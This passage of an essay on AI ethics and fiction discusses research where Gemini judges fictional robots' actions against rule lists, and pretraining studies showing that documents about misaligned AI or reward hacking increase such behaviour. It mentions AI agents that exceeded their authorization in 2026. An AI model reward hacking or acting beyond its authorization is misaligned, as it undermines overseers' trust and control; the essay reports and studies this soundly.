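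The researchers also gave Gemini "constitutions," or lists of rules, and asked whether each answer broke them. Gemini scored 95.8% with a version of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics that it had revised. The researchers then told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad. Its score fell to 23.3% without rules, but was still 92.3% with 128 rules that it had drawn from science fiction and revised ten times. That rulebook is about 309,000 characters long, most of the length of a novel, and a robot would have to consult it before acting.

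One of the unrevised rules, from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, forbade robots from starting violence against humans except in immediate self-defense. The hosts could have cited this exception in the first-season finale, since Ford thought they needed a way to defend themselves. Gemini found this loophole and revised the rule to prohibit self-defense that risks harming a person.

The gap between 21.2% and 79.4% is less reassuring than it looks, because it reflects fiction more than AI. Writers need machines to make bad decisions to create conflict, a bias that Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge. They also concede that asking whether an answer breaks a rule is easier than asking whether it is desirable, which favors the constitutions. And because the model wrote the scenarios from memory, it got some of the plots wrong, and the material may already have been familiar to it when it answered.

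A more serious limit is that Gemini only judged other agents' actions and didn't have to act itself. A person can score perfectly on an ethics exam and still steal, and the OpenAI agents that exceeded their authorization in 2026 might well have marked that behavior as wrong on a test.

For the same reason, Sermanet and colleagues overreach when they think their results challenge what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. According to their automated analysis, misreading instructions is the most common reason for bad decisions by fictional machines, at 14.8%, and modern models understand instructions well. But the thesis allows for a machine that understands exactly what people want and pursues something else, just as Ford knew that Theresa wanted to live and had her killed anyway.

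### Stories in the training data

Stories about AI might influence language models as well as people, because the models learn from text. Their training data contains a lot of writing about machines that deceive and kill people. If a model learns from this writing how an AI is supposed to behave, the stories could help make themselves true, much like the forecast about Caleb.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining*, a controlled experiment on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They trained several models with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers each and varied how much of the text discussed AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI notably increased misaligned behavior. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training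 of the kind that turns a raw model into an assistant weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

An earlier experiment at Anthropic provides similar evidence. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Nathan Hu and colleagues (2025) further trained models on invented documents. Some claimed that Claude often engages in reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Models trained on them became more likely to do this, even though the documents discussed the behavior without demonstrating it. Standard training afterward removed the most extreme behavior.

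Both results support the general worry, but neither shows that *Westworld* in particular does harm. Tice and colleagues studied discourse about AI as a whole, so their figures don't separate the effects of novels, news reports and safety papers. Their models were small by current standards, and a larger one might be better at telling a plot from a description of itself, or might learn more from both. The experimenters also deliberately increased the amount of text about AI in the training data. If everything ever written about *Westworld* came to 100 million words in a training set of 10 trillion, it would make up one word in every 100,000.

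It is also unclear what a model would learn from the series. The hosts kill people, but most of them are victims before they turn violent, and Maeve gives up her freedom in order to look for a child. A recap might teach a model that machines rebel, or that torturing servants is likely to make them fight back.

Even if further research confirms the effect, writers needn't stop inventing dangerous machines. If they did, people would lose the warnings in those stories, and the training data would still contain a century of older stories. The drop from 45% to 9% came from adding documents about AI that behaves well, which developers can do without writers changing their stories. Tice and colleagues recommend that developers plan for alignment during pretraining as well as afterward. Sermanet and colleagues turned fictional machines' mistakes into rules against repeating them.
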